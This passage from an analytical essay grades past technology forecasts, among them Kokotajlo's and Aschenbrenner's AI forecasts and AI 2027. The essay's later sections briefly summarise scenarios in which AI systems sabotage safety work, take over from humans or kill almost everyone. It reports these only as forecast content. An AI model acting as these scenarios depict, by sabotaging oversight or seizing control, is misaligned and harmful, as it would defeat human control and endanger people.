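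The grading rule is reasonable, but it may explain part of that last result because it allowed larger errors in longer forecasts. A forecast with a single target date counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had a window from 1997 to 2003, while one made in 1967 for 2000 had a window from about 1990 to 2010.

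One of Mullins's examples comes very close to distinguishing a technology from its use. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because companies had developed some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by that year did not. Mullins labelled the forecasts by method, time frame, subject, type of publication and geography, but not by this distinction, so the study could not compare how accurate the two kinds were.

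Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters are as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This does not necessarily contradict the common view that technology forecasts are too optimistic, because a timing error can be calculated only for events that have happened. For example, a forecast that flying cars would be commonplace by 2010 is left out of the average error because they still are not commonplace.

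These studies are also less independent than they appear. Mullins was a co-author of the 2013 paper, and *The Year 2000* was one of the 16 documents in the 2018 sample.

### How predictable costs are

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are a much cleaner test, because the forecast is a number and the outcome is on record. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. They found that surprises tend to persist. If a cost falls faster than expected one year, it will probably do so the next year too, which makes long forecasts less accurate. Their fuller formula for the expected squared error, on a logarithmic scale, is

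K²·[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

As in the basic model, K is the year-to-year scatter, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The new term, θ, measures how much of one year's unexpected change carries over into the next. A θ of 0.63 matched the actual errors. If θ is zero, the formula gives squared errors about half as large as those observed.

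They applied the model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The price had been falling about 10% a year, K was 0.15, and the model used 33 yearly price changes. These figures give the following forecasts, in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Central forecast per watt | Typical error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | a factor of 1.6 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | a factor of 2.1 |
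| 2030 | $0.15 | a factor of 2.8 |

This model still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The price actually fell faster than the central forecast. Our World in Data's 2019 price is about $0.34 a watt in 2013 dollars, compared with a forecast of $0.45. By 2025 Chinese panels sold for around ten cents a watt, or about seven cents in 2013 dollars, which is less than a third of the central forecast for that year but within the model's 95% range.

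A scenario writer might not be able to use a range that wide. Home solar power at $0.05 a watt could attract different customers and lead to different electricity tariffs than at $0.50 a watt. So a trend forecast can be good by statistical standards and still leave several scenarios open, even before anyone asks how people will use the product.

Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies have the largest scatter. The scatter, K, rises by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale, and DNA sequencing had both the fastest improvement and the largest scatter in their sample. Futurists tend to build scenarios on these fast-moving technologies, where errors in the trend can be largest.

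The results apply only to technologies that were getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, because they showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster at the start of the record would not have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had enough data to test this.

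Using the experience curve does little to prevent such errors. Lafond and colleagues found that when extrapolation over time was too optimistic, the experience curve was usually too optimistic by a similar amount. Getting the same answer from both methods therefore doesn't provide two independent pieces of evidence.

### When the numbers failed

Official and expert forecasts for nuclear power were badly wrong. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Forecasts of how much countries would build were no better. One 1967 forecast in Mullins's data, evidently from Kahn and Wiener's book, predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from a planned 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. It must refer to nuclear power, since the six member countries already had far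 more capacity of other kinds. In 2000 those six countries had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, roughly a quarter of the forecast.

For nuclear power, the scenario was more accurate than the numerical forecasts, at least in some places. Reactors became a major source of electricity in Europe and supplied about three quarters of France's. Someone who predicted only that large state-backed utilities would run many reactors would have been right about France but wrong about Italy, which closed its last reactors in 1990.

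Official forecasters made the opposite error with solar power. For years the central scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly solar installations levelling off or growing slowly, while actual installations multiplied. The IEA defends these scenarios by saying that they show the effects of existing and announced policies and are not forecasts. Lovins defended his soft path in a similar way, and the IEA's defence has the same drawback, because many readers used the figures as forecasts.

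Such errors are consistent with Ascher's *Forecasting* (1978), which reviewed fifty years of expert forecasts of population, economics, energy, transport and technology. Ascher found that accuracy depended mainly on a forecaster's core assumptions and much less on the sophistication of the method. A planner who assumes that electricity demand will double every ten years will get much the same wrong answer by extending a line on a graph as by running a large computer model. Ascher called keeping such an assumption after the facts have changed "assumption drag". A good example is the energy forecasts of the 1970s, which assumed that energy use would rise in step with economic output.

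Ascher's conclusion can be reconciled with the finding that quantitative methods do better. A model fitted to recent data can correct an outdated assumption if the data cover what has changed. The economic models of the 1970s lacked such data.

### Futurists under a strict reading

Professional futurists make far more scenario claims than statisticians do. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people for their mistakes, and graded their predictions as written. Kurzweil scored 7% (4 of 59 predictions), the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague to score or too far ahead to judge.

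These figures are much lower than the 42% that Armstrong's main group of volunteers gave Kurzweil's 2009 predictions. Luu graded a different list of predictions and was also much stricter, giving no credit for near misses. Futurists have given themselves higher scores. On his blog, Andy Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines put his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and found Albright's results sobering.

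Luu also graded some people who did well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu concludes that deep knowledge of a subject makes for better forecasts, which does not fit well with Wise's finding that expertise hardly mattered. But he admits that he picked the successful forecasters from memory, which could bias the comparison. Caplan also won mostly by betting against other people's dramatic predictions, which is a good way to win bets but gives little idea of what the future will look like.

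One of Dixon's forecasts failed almost entirely because of its linking claim. In 1998 he saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. Luu judges that he was roughly right about the cost. But a household needs a second line only if the first is busy, and by 2005 broadband could carry voice and data over one line, while family members had their own mobile phones. Dixon had himself predicted that mobile phones and digital technology would spread, even faster than they did, so he had reason to doubt his forecast about telephone lines, but he did not connect the two predictions.

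Dixon made a similar mistake about billing. He expected calls to become so cheap that companies would stop recording them individually, because the records would cost more than the calls. He didn't account for the falling cost of the records, even though he expected storage to become much cheaper and a record of who called whom takes up very little data compared with the call itself.

### Why uses are harder to foresee

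Dixon assumed that cheaper lines would lead to more of the same thing, but forecasters more often assume that a new technology will replace an old one. In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) studied past predictions of how information and communication technology would affect traffic, and identified seven pitfalls. One was simple substitution, as when a forecaster assumes that each day worked at home removes a day's travel and changes nothing else. Another was overlooking how people change their activities once they have the technology. Someone who no longer commutes may move further from the office, or drive to the gym at lunchtime. Online shopping saves a trip to the shop but puts a delivery van on the road.

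They also observed that early promises for a technology tend to be sweeping and later ones more modest. They think this reflects incentives as well as naivety, because bold promises help developers win attention and money. If so, collections of published forecasts contain too many enthusiastic ones, and the failure rate for scenario claims partly reflects who had a motive to publish.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, considers people's choices the main difficulty. Inventors do not know what, if anything, people will want to do with a new device. The railway is Odlyzko's best example of a new technology failing to replace an old one. Both its supporters and its opponents expected it to replace the horse, but the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905. Trains carried more goods and passengers over long distances, and horses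 had to get them to and from the station.

Odlyzko applies the same reasoning to telecommuting and argues that better communication has gone together with more travel for about two centuries. After the COVID-19 pandemic, many office workers continued to work partly from home, and public transport in large American cities lost passengers. Yet by 2023 Americans were driving about as many miles as in 2019. Odlyzko's rule held for total driving but would have been a poor guide for planning commuter railways.

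The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that a new technology is often of little use until somebody invents something to complement it, and that nobody can be sure what that will be. His best-known example is the laser, first demonstrated in 1960. Lawyers at Bell Laboratories were at first reluctant to patent it because they saw no use for it in telephones. It became central to telephone networks only after engineers had developed glass fibre clear enough to carry light over long distances, from about 1970. To predict this use, even a forecaster who knew exactly how lasers would improve would also have had to foresee the fibre.

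This explanation also fits Moravec's household robot, which lacked good hands, and Collins's genetic tests, which lacked treatments that depended on the result. But almost any product that failed to appear was missing some complement, so the explanation helps with forecasting only if the forecaster names the missing part in advance. Kahn and Wiener did better than Bell's lawyers on the laser. By 1967 they listed communication among its many uses, and Albright's panel rated that item among the four best on the list.

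### Is the pattern common?

The studies give success rates for different kinds of forecast, but these rates don't show how often a forecast gets the trend right and the scenario wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of trend claims and 40% of scenario claims come true, and that every forecast contains one of each. If the two are independent, 36% of forecasts will have the trend right and the scenario wrong (0.6 × 0.6). Both parts will be right in 24% of cases, both wrong in 24%, and only the scenario right in 16%. A right trend with a wrong scenario would then be the most common outcome simply because scenarios are harder to predict.

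If 60% of trends and 40% of scenarios prove right, the share of forecasts with the right trend and the wrong scenario could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It is 20% if scenarios come true only when their trends do, and 60% if they come true only when their trends fail. Finding the real figure would require grading both parts of the same forecasts, which none of the researchers from Wise to Luu did.

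The case studies cannot fill this gap, because anyone writing about failed scenarios can choose the ones that failed. A critic could collect equally good cases in which both the trend and the scenario were right, such as Moore's forecasts about components and home computers. Wise's result best answers this objection, because he compared effects with technical changes across a large body of predictions rather than starting from famous failures. His result supports the view that scenarios are harder to predict than trends, but it does not show that accurate trend forecasts usually come with wrong scenarios.

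Vague language makes the count even harder. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Such a facility resembles Greenberger's information utility. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

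Forecasts with precise-looking numbers can also be ambiguous. Muehlhauser counts as precise a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. New cars that year averaged about 28, but all the cars on the road averaged about 22, so whether the forecast was right depends on which cars the forecaster meant. Other forecasts are clear but hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but Mullins's team could not find a count for exactly that year.

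It is unclear which way these problems bias the results. A numerical forecast can fail by a small margin, and Mullins would record a solar cell that reached 36% efficiency instead of a predicted 40% as only a partial success. A scenario claim such as "pervasive business use" has no number to narrowly miss, which gives scenario claims an advantage. However, researchers usually drop the forecasts they cannot verify, which was more than half of the 2,279 in the 2012 study. If the vaguest scenarios were also the weakest, dropping them made the rest look better, though some sound and unremarkable forecasts must have been dropped too.

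Muehlhauser lists several other obstacles. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a score of 50% could mean good judgement or severe overconfidence. Hardly anyone recorded what a simple method or an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, and he is not convinced by the random guesses that Mullins and Fye used for comparison. Most forecasters also had little reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. And because the studies were not experiments, they cannot show that a method caused the accuracy associated with it. He concludes that he has learned little from old forecasting exercises about whether long-range forecasting works, and he doubts how far their results apply to the questions a grant-maker faces today.

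He regards the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work as the closest to an exception. Tetlock asked experts precise questions with fixed answers and recorded their probabilities, some for events 25 years away. Once the long-range forecasts could be checked, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage. Both questions concern governments rather than technical trends, so even among forecasts about institutions, some are considerably easier than others.

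## AI scenarios of 2021 and 2024: What 2026 Looks Like and Situational Awareness

Two well-known AI forecasts give enough detail to grade their trend and scenario claims separately. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Both started from the growth in computing used to train AI models, then described companies, politics and governments.

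### Three measures of AI progress

AI forecasters usually count progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a threefold increase is about half of one. The unit is convenient because the combined effect of several multiplicative gains can be found by adding their OOMs.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train its language model GPT-2 (2019) and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4 (2023). Training compute therefore rose by 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude in four years.

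*Effective compute* also counts improvements in algorithms:

E = C · A

Here C is the number of FLOP, and A is the factor by which new algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach the same performance. If a company uses ten times as much computing and its algorithms need a third as much as before, effective compute rises 30-fold, or about 1.5 OOMs. Outsiders can estimate C from the number of chips and how long they ran. A is harder to measure because it requires training models with both the old and the new methods, and the leading companies have stopped publishing such results.

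*Time horizon* measures what a model can do rather than the resources used to build it. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in 2025. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half the tasks that take people two hours, though it may need only minutes to do one.

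### Kokotajlo's story up to 2024

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He took his figures for cheaper computing and better algorithms largely from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had forecast when AI might transform the economy.

For 2022, "What 2026 Looks Like" described chatbots that people would enjoy but find erratic and rather shallow. It also described programmers starting to combine several copies of a model into "bureaucracies", in which one part calls on another or checks its work. ChatGPT came out that November, and software for AI agents now works much as the scenario described.

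For 2023, Kokotajlo expected wild hype, and models that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train but earn the money back within about a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, according to *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo graded himself.

His forecast for 2024 was more mixed. He wrote that companies would train nothing substantially bigger and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That was a good estimate, since xAI's Grok-2, trained that year, used about 3 × 10²⁵. But he expected the growth in chatbot users to slow and new factories to relieve the chip shortage, and neither happened. He placed US limits on chip exports to China in 2024, but they began in 2022. He also mentioned "Harris' election" in passing. Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate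 that year but lost.

Jonny Spicer graded 35 predictions for these three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The totals are the sums of the yearly figures, since Spicer's own total row contains an adding mistake.)

More than half of the claims were fully right, though the share fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024. Spicer's impression was that the technical claims did better than those about society. He spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and gave "The hype is building" the same weight as a figure for FLOP. He first compared that figure with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with unusually little computing, which would have made the forecast 14 times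 too high. A reader suggested Grok-2 instead, which was the right comparison because Kokotajlo had forecast the largest training run.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about making them "run longer" before they answered. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024. He also correctly predicted that safety researchers would build situations that tempted models to misbehave, and that people would argue about what the confusing results meant.

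"What 2026 Looks Like" was wrong about how agents would develop. In its scenario, companies train language models to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and then apply the same method to useful work. An AI called Cicero did reach human level at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than in the scenario. But it had little to do with the agents that followed, which companies trained on coding, mathematics and web research.

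"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that 2026 would bring AI assistants that did valuable work, a stock market boom, a new chip shortage and no visible acceleration in world economic growth. It also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly. The real number is over a billion, so this forecast was too low, but the general picture was very accurate for 2021.

One of the products Kokotajlo predicted for 2026 was an AI friend that played video games with its user. He told Collier that he had not considered how much it would cost to process the images, or how little revenue the feature would add, and that he should have done more "napkin math" on the business side. AI models did become able to play video games. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after months of play and about 112,000 steps, and a newer Claude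 model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. But AI companies have not made a major product of AI that plays games with users.

### The propaganda that failed to appear

The largest part of the story that failed was its political forecast. Kokotajlo expected governments, parties and companies to train models on audience reactions so that the models learned to shift opinions. He expected the internet to have split by 2026 into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. In one example, Mormons set up a "Christian Coalition" with its own email service, social network and payment system.

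*What 2026 Looks Like* predicted that once AI made persuasion cheap and effective, powerful groups would use it heavily and people would retreat into separate systems. Kokotajlo now says he was probably wrong about this. He suggests that in 2021 he extrapolated from technology companies openly moderating speech in a left-leaning direction, and that the companies then stopped or changed sides. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and some users left for rival networks, but neither development required AI. Collier adds that people rarely change their core political beliefs, and that developers have struggled to give a model a political slant very different from that of its training text.

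He still thinks AI propaganda may be as strong as he feared without anyone noticing, because anyone doing it well would hide it. That may be true of the persuasion itself, which outsiders can hardly measure. But everybody would have seen the four territories he forecast, so concealment can't explain their absence.

### A late trend and a punctual story

Kokotajlo's most explicit trend claim was that a model that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 would cost $10 million by 2025. He expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to each cut the cost tenfold. A tenfold gain from algorithms in five years is 58% a year, which is faster than Cotra had assumed. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices but had put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when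 it was about 200%. If Alexander is right, algorithms improved 243-fold over five years, and Kokotajlo's tenfold estimate was about 24 times too low.

The technical part of the story nevertheless arrived on time or early. Unlike in most of the earlier cases, the scenario proved more accurate than one of the main trends behind it. The slow trend may explain why Spicer found the predictions too pessimistic about what models could do, but it had less effect on the order of events. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be after a model that predicts text, then after a chatbot, and so on, and that he had been lucky with the exact years.

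Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the predictions about propaganda. He was already working with Kokotajlo on the sequel, AI 2027, so he was not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo has proposed a fairer test, comparing his story with any equally detailed one from 2021, and nobody seems to have produced a better one. But he also recalls that people he knew at AI companies found the story about right at the time, so a well-informed insider might have scored nearly as well.

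The grades also leave out the boldest part of the forecast, an unfinished draft for 2027 in which AI takes over from humans. Kokotajlo, who disclosed this later, thought many readers had agreed with the story up to 2026 without realising that, in his view, it led to that outcome.

### Aschenbrenner's count of the OOMs

In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimated how much effective compute had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and how much it would grow in the next four years. He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold.

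| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Better use of models | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Two trends of half an order of magnitude a year add up to four orders of magnitude over four years, a 10,000-fold increase. Aschenbrenner's best guess was five, a 100,000-fold increase. The extra factor of ten has to come from growth faster than the trends, most likely from the $100 billion computing cluster that he called only plausible. Without that extra factor, the second jump would be smaller than the first.

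Aschenbrenner called the last row "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious obstacles to making full use of a model, for example by training it on human feedback, letting it reason step by step, or giving it tools. In METR's tests of GPT-4, the base model completed 5% of a set of tasks, the released version 20%, and a version with better training and tools nearly 40%. He thought the gains from unhobbling were about as large as those from computing or algorithms, but he did not measure them on the same scale.

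The best technical forecast in *Situational Awareness* was that a fairly small amount of extra training might let models use millions of tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning. Models in 2024 could make good use of only a few hundred, which the essay compared to a few minutes of human thought. o1 appeared three months after the essay. At 100 tokens a minute and 40 hours a week, a million tokens correspond to about a month of work. This measure resembles a time horizon but is easier to meet, because a model can write a million tokens without finishing anything that would take a person a month.

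The claim that links OOMs to abilities is loose. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and inferred that another jump of the same size would bring models to expert level. School years are not equal steps in ability, so the comparison cannot show how much the next five OOMs will add. He said that his error bars were large and that companies might run out of text to train on. Still, without giving a probability, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

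### From trend lines to a national project

The later chapters contain most of the scenario claims. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and democracies would form a coalition. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He acknowledged that the project need not involve literal nationalisation and might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

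Aschenbrenner insisted that his claim was mainly a description of what would happen, so he cannot defend it as Lovins defended his soft path, by saying it was never a forecast. He reasoned that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave such a powerful weapon to a chief executive. He took the Manhattan Project and the sudden response to COVID-19 in March 2020 as precedents for a government that reacts late and then on an enormous scale.

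*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts the premises about computing, AGI and military importance as believable but rejects the conclusion. That is reasonable, because a government that wants to control a technology can buy the product, license it, restrict its export or own the laboratory. Growth in effective compute may force governments to pay attention without determining which of these they choose.

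### Four scorecards

An audit in June 2025 found that public data roughly supported Aschenbrenner's numbers. xAI's Grok 3 had used more computing than the trend implied, while several models from other companies had used less. Investment, chip production and electricity use were close to forecast. The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of the forecast of about 300,000, and revenue was several months behind.

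The audit's support for the algorithmic trend is weaker than it looks. It combined gains that researchers had reported for individual methods, without knowing how far they overlapped, and its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 OOM a year. Over four years, that means a gain of anywhere from sixfold to 1,600-fold. Kokotajlo had assumed the lower rate in 2021, so the audit is not firm evidence that his rate was too low or that Aschenbrenner was right.

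Jamie Harris assessed the whole of *Situational Awareness* in *How did Leopold do* (March 2026). Harris found that investment and algorithmic progress were ahead of forecast, test results were about as expected, and revenue and the government's response were behind. Aschenbrenner correctly expected sharper competition with China, but he did not expect Chinese companies to innovate independently or open models to do as well as they did.

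Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the analysis, and Google's Gemini checked it for errors in two rounds. Harris wrote the prompts and chose the presentation. AI grading saves a lot of work, but Spicer's experiment gives some reason for caution. When he had OpenAI's o3-mini grade Kokotajlo's predictions, its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. That was an older model without web search, and Claude in 2026 was much better. A more lasting problem is that any grader, human or AI, has to interpret vague claims, and readers may not notice the interpretation chosen. Harris published the sources for each grade and added a section on China after a reader objected that the first version had neglected it.

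A third scorecard, published in June 2026, covered eight predictions. It marked three as on track (abilities in office work, effective compute and investment), one as wrong (the decline of open models), two as open and two as too early to grade. Its author used Claude for research and drafting but set the grades personally, and stated in advance what evidence would change them. However, the grade for effective compute relied on the audit from a year earlier, so the two favourable scorecards contained only one set of measurements between them.

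Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, sorted the forecasts by subject, which comes closest to separating trend claims from scenario claims. He concluded that by May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or had good support, including the one that electrical power would limit American data centres more than chips would. Most of the political forecasts had not come true or had gone the other way. His explanation is that computing and electricity use follow fairly regular processes, while political outcomes depend on elections, individual leaders and changing coalitions.

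That fits the earlier evidence, but Dubach's political list mixes forecasts with advice. When Aschenbrenner asked whether anyone would have built the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, he was warning against placing AI clusters there. The US government ignored that warning when it later approved chip exports to the Emirates, but he had not predicted that it would listen. The explanation is also easier to apply in hindsight, since processor clock speeds looked like a regular process until 2004.

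### The forecasts in December 2026

Since the audit, cluster size has nearly caught up with Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 gigawatt around 2026. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) put xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, though this is the capacity of the whole site, and xAI may not use all of it for a single training run.

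Whether the revenue forecast was right depends on its wording. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) asked when "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" would earn $100 billion a year from AI. OpenAI's revenue had recently doubled in six months. He assumed that a company would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and, extending that rate "very naively", arrived at mid-2026. (Doubling every six months from January 2025 gives $80 billion in July 2026 and $100 billion in September.) Microsoft passed $10 billion on time, with $13 billion in January 2025. But the best figure Harris could find in March 2026 was $60 billion, and Dubach found in May that Google had not reached $100 billion. On the exact wording, the forecast probably missed its date.

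In the chapter on the national project, Aschenbrenner wrote more loosely of $100 billion or more for "big tech companies" by 2025 or 2026. If that means the industry's combined revenue, he was close. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026, according to the investment newsletter Root Capital's *'Overstretched' valuations, and Anthropic growing 50% in a few weeks*. It doubled about every two months, three times as fast as Aschenbrenner's rate. OpenAI was earning at least $25 billion a year that spring. Adding up the whole industry's revenue risks counting some sales twice, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models.

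He was less accurate about who would buy AI and who would sell it. To show that $100 billion was plausible, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in about $140 billion a year. The fastest growth instead came from Anthropic, a young company that sells mainly to other companies and to programmers.

Aschenbrenner is usually said to have predicted that open models, which anyone can download, would fade, and the June 2026 scorecard marked that claim wrong. He actually wrote that "open source will have a much harder time competing", because the leading companies now kept their methods secret. In June the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the leading closed ones, and in December they are still some months behind. That lasting gap could count as a harder time competing, but American companies,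 including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap and work well, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). Since those models are winning customers, "wrong" still seems the better grade, though the case for it is weaker than if he had written that open models would fade.

Aschenbrenner expected the most important advances towards AGI to leak from American companies to China's government within one to two years. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) included this forecast in its summary of the essay. The two years ended in June 2026, and nobody has been able to settle whether he was right. There is no public proof of a theft on the scale he described, but a successful one might stay secret for years, and he did not say what evidence would count. Dubach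 argues that Chinese companies caught up by reading papers and working out rivals' methods, without needing to steal models.

Dubach also reads the essay as expecting tighter export controls, and found that they had loosened. The US government scrapped a broad rule on AI chip exports in May 2025, agreed in December to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026. But a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly reversed this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). With this rule in place, the forecast should probably be graded as mixed rather than wrong.

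The US government has also become much more involved with the AI companies, though mostly by controlling what they release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the change. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would let officials examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

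These events support Aschenbrenner's view that the national security state would not leave advanced AI to private companies. The arrangement differs from his forecast because the companies still own the models, pay for the data centres and compete with one another. He considered regulation in the essay but thought it would be too slow. The closest thing to his project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 in language that recalled the Manhattan Project. It uses the Energy Department's laboratories to apply AI to science, and has not merged any companies or received trillions from Congress.

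The later deadline in "Situational Awareness" is the end of 2028. If the companies form a joint venture under a defence contract by then, the essay will have correctly predicted an institution that few people expected in 2024. If the government only continues to approve releases, whether the forecast was right will depend on how broadly readers interpret "some form of".

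## AI 2027 and its grades, April 2025 to November 2026

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI after writing his 2021 story, left in 2024, and started the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. On 3 April 2025 the group published a sequel with far more numbers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies automate their own research and, by the end of 2027, build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task.

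In AI 2027, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, AI has sped up software research at the leading company to 1.5 times its normal pace. A year later, AI can do nearly all the coding, and China steals the company's model. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, and researchers see signs that their systems are sabotaging safety work. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people keep control. So far, graders can check only the opening chapters, which cover 2025 and 2026.

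### Building the scenario

The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then threw away the complete draft and started again. It drew on trend extrapolations, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are war games in which players act as companies and governments.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland said the group made its computing forecasts early and copied them into the scenario, where it could adjust them later without changing much else. Moving the climax to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the group mostly left it alone. He said the date forecasts published alongside the story were mainly an explanation of the group's reasoning. The story was therefore based on the computing forecasts, but the published timeline model largely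 justified a date the story already contained.

AI 2027 has one leading firm, OpenBrain, with its rivals three to nine months behind. OpenBrain is fictional, to avoid singling out a real company. Having a single leader simplified the plot, but it was also a scenario claim that one company would be clearly ahead.

### The most likely year and the median

When the group began writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the start of runaway progress was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028. Alexander explained at the time, in Astral Codex Ten, that the group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one in five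 chance of moving that quickly.

When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, its most likely year often comes before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and the remaining 48% to later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

The scenario's date of mid-2027 was 27 months after publication, and Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 was 39 months after, so his median implied that events would move at about 70% of the depicted speed (27/39). Any later grade close to 70% would count against the scenario's dates but would be almost exactly what its lead author expected.

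### The pace multiplier

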